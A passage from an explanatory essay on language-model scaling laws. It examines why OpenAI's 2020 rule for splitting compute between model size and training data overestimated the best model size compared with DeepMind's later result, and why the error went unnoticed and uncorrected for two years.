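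The ratios that suited all three models ranged from 1.8 to 11.5, with a geometric mean of about 5. If the ratio is fixed, model size grows in proportion to training length, and compute grows as the square of either. Model size therefore grows as compute to the power of 0.50, the same exponent as DeepMind's. The crossing points also give 0.50, since compute rises sevenfold from the first to the second and the geometric mean of the two competing sizes rises 2.67-fold (ln 2.67 / ln 7 = 0.50).

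At five tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute budget would have been enough to train a model with about 100 billion parameters on 510 billion tokens. By the corrected loss formula, this model would have used about 17% more compute than necessary, compared with about 64% for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues cited Komatsuzaki's paper and noted parallels with their own findings, such as power-law learning curves, but did not discuss its different advice on allocation.

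Other published results were mixed. If the best model size grows as the amount of data to the power p, it grows as compute to the power p/(1+p). The table applies this conversion to those results.

| Source | Models | p | Implied size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | LSTMs | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Komatsuzaki | Transformers | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-103 | Transformer-XL | 1.3 | 0.57 |
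| Rosenfeld and colleagues, Penn Treebank | LSTMs | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Transformers | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-2 | LSTMs | 4.6 | 0.82 |

Published values of the exponent ran from 0.41 to 0.82, and OpenAI's was within that range. The lowest value is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for a given dataset without limiting compute. Still, that spread gave a careful planner reason to measure the exponent again before extrapolating it to a budget hundreds of times larger.

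Google's T5 paper, "Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer" (October 2019), compared ways to use four times as much compute. The starting model had 220 million parameters and scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE. Training it for four times as long raised the score to 74.7, doubling both size and training time raised it to 77.2, and quadrupling the size raised it to 78.0. On five of seven measures, though, doubling both did slightly better than quadrupling the size. OpenAI's rule would have increased the size 2.8-fold, between these two options. The test was a poor check on that rule because the starting model had already trained on about 156 tokens per parameter, a point from which even DeepMind's ratio favours a larger model.

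Some of the best clues were in OpenAI's own paper. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that short runs might be able to use higher learning rates, which they had not tried, and that they might have failed to tune some important setting, such as momentum. They compared different schedules only by the loss at the end of training, but recommended stopping well before that point. They also found that the best number of updates grew with compute C only as C^0.03, so slowly that they thought it might not grow at all. Porian and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's chart this number was often near or below the 3,000 updates used for warmup. If the best training length stays almost constant while compute grows by orders of magnitude, there is reason to check whether something in the setup is keeping it constant.

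### Why the error was hard to see

A developer who compared the two rules on small runs would have found almost no difference in loss. The table gives the model size each rule recommends and the loss the corrected formula predicts.

| Budget (PF-days) | Best size, 2020 rule | Best size, corrected 2022 formula | Extra loss with the 2020 size (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | Less than 0.001 |
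| 12 | 4.7 billion | 2.8 billion | 0.01 |
| 100 | 23 billion | 8.4 billion | 0.02 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 310 billion | 53 billion | 0.04 |

The two rules give the same model size at about 1 PF-day, inside the range OpenAI had measured, and diverge as the budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that chance differences between runs changed the loss by about 0.02 nats. Even at 100 PF-days, following the wrong rule raised the loss by no more than that. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules' model sizes at 12 PF-days, where the corrected formula puts the smaller model's advantage at only 0.01 nats. With OpenAI's level of noise, the larger model could easily have had the lower loss in a single pair of runs.

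OpenAI also had little reason to think that the exact size mattered. It calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The corrected formula gives similar figures, 12% and 19% for those two sizes. But the rule's error in estimating the best size grew with compute, reaching a factor of six at GPT-3's budget.

Fitting a trend through the best sizes at many budgets avoids the noise problem, but small runs can bias the trend. Every error that Porian and colleagues found fades as models grow. In large models, the output layer is a small share of the compute, a fixed warmup is a small share of training, and the loss depends less on tuning. DeepMind largely avoided these errors by using bigger models and counting all the parameters. A laboratory that relied on small runs in 2020 would have needed to know what to correct.

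Porian and colleagues knew, in a sense, what answer to aim for, because they were trying to explain the difference between two published results. Their tuning sweep trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepMind's result, which could have favoured settings that reproduce that result. They checked for this and estimated that ideal tuning would change the exponent by less than 0.032 and move it further from OpenAI's. They also used the same settings on a second dataset and got an exponent of 0.52. But a team in 2020 would not have had this target, and might have stopped making corrections at an exponent of 0.60.

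Komatsuzaki's evidence also looks better now than it did then. It consisted of two crossing points between three small models trained on shuffled news sentences, with a vocabulary of about 800,000 whole words. Komatsuzaki called the ratio a heuristic and hoped others would test it at a larger scale. OpenAI had far more runs over a far wider range, so it would have been odd for its researchers to drop their own measurement for this one.

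Fitting a curve to the results can introduce error even when the experiments are good. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the method in which DeepMind fitted a parabola to the losses at each training budget. The true curve isn't a parabola, so the method misestimates the best model size even with noise-free data. The bias depends on how widely the tested sizes are spaced, whether they are centred on the best one, and how much the exponents for size and data differ. Applied to the published results for Meta's Llama 3, the method recommends a model that is slightly too small, which would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

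The best exponent may also depend on the training recipe. Barkeshli and colleagues used a different method to set initial parameters and learning rates across network widths, and got about 0.42, a result they call preliminary. If the result holds for large models, a laboratory that changes its recipe needs to measure the split again.

### Two years without a correction

These obstacles explain why OpenAI could not have confidently arrived at 20 tokens per parameter, but they do less to justify trusting the exponent of 0.73. Adding the omitted compute to existing runs, or repeating the small experiments with a shorter warmup, would have been enough to cast doubt on it. Neither check needed the later work on tuning, and together they would have removed most of the error. An exponent near 0.6 would have given OpenAI good reason to train a few medium-sized models on different amounts of text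 before choosing GPT-3's size.

Cost doesn't explain the delay either. A university group could have afforded the experiments, and the developers of Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were spending far more on single training runs. Kaplan and colleagues had also pointed out that a smaller model would be cheaper to run.

A more likely reason is that nothing seemed wrong. People could check the loss forecast, and GPT-3's loss came out close to it even though the split of compute between model size and data was wrong. Porian and colleagues found that this kind of forecast could be accurate despite the mistakes. The long warmup and large batches made OpenAI's small models look worse than they should have, while the uncounted output layer made them appear to use less compute than they did. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the curve of best loss against compute was almost the same before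 and after the corrections.

Henighan and colleagues found similar results for images, video and mathematics, which also seemed to confirm the rule. But Porian and colleagues note that this study left the same compute uncounted and used the same long warmup. Because developers kept to about 300 billion tokens, nobody had a large model with a very different ratio of tokens to parameters for comparison.

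Checking also became more worthwhile as budgets grew, because the large models that followed GPT-3 wasted a bigger share of their compute than GPT-3 had. DeepMind investigated this only after it had trained Gopher. It largely misidentified what was wrong with the old rule, but it found a much better one by training models of many sizes on many amounts of text and comparing their final losses. OpenAI could have run that comparison on a smaller scale in 2020 without first knowing about the output layer or the warmup.
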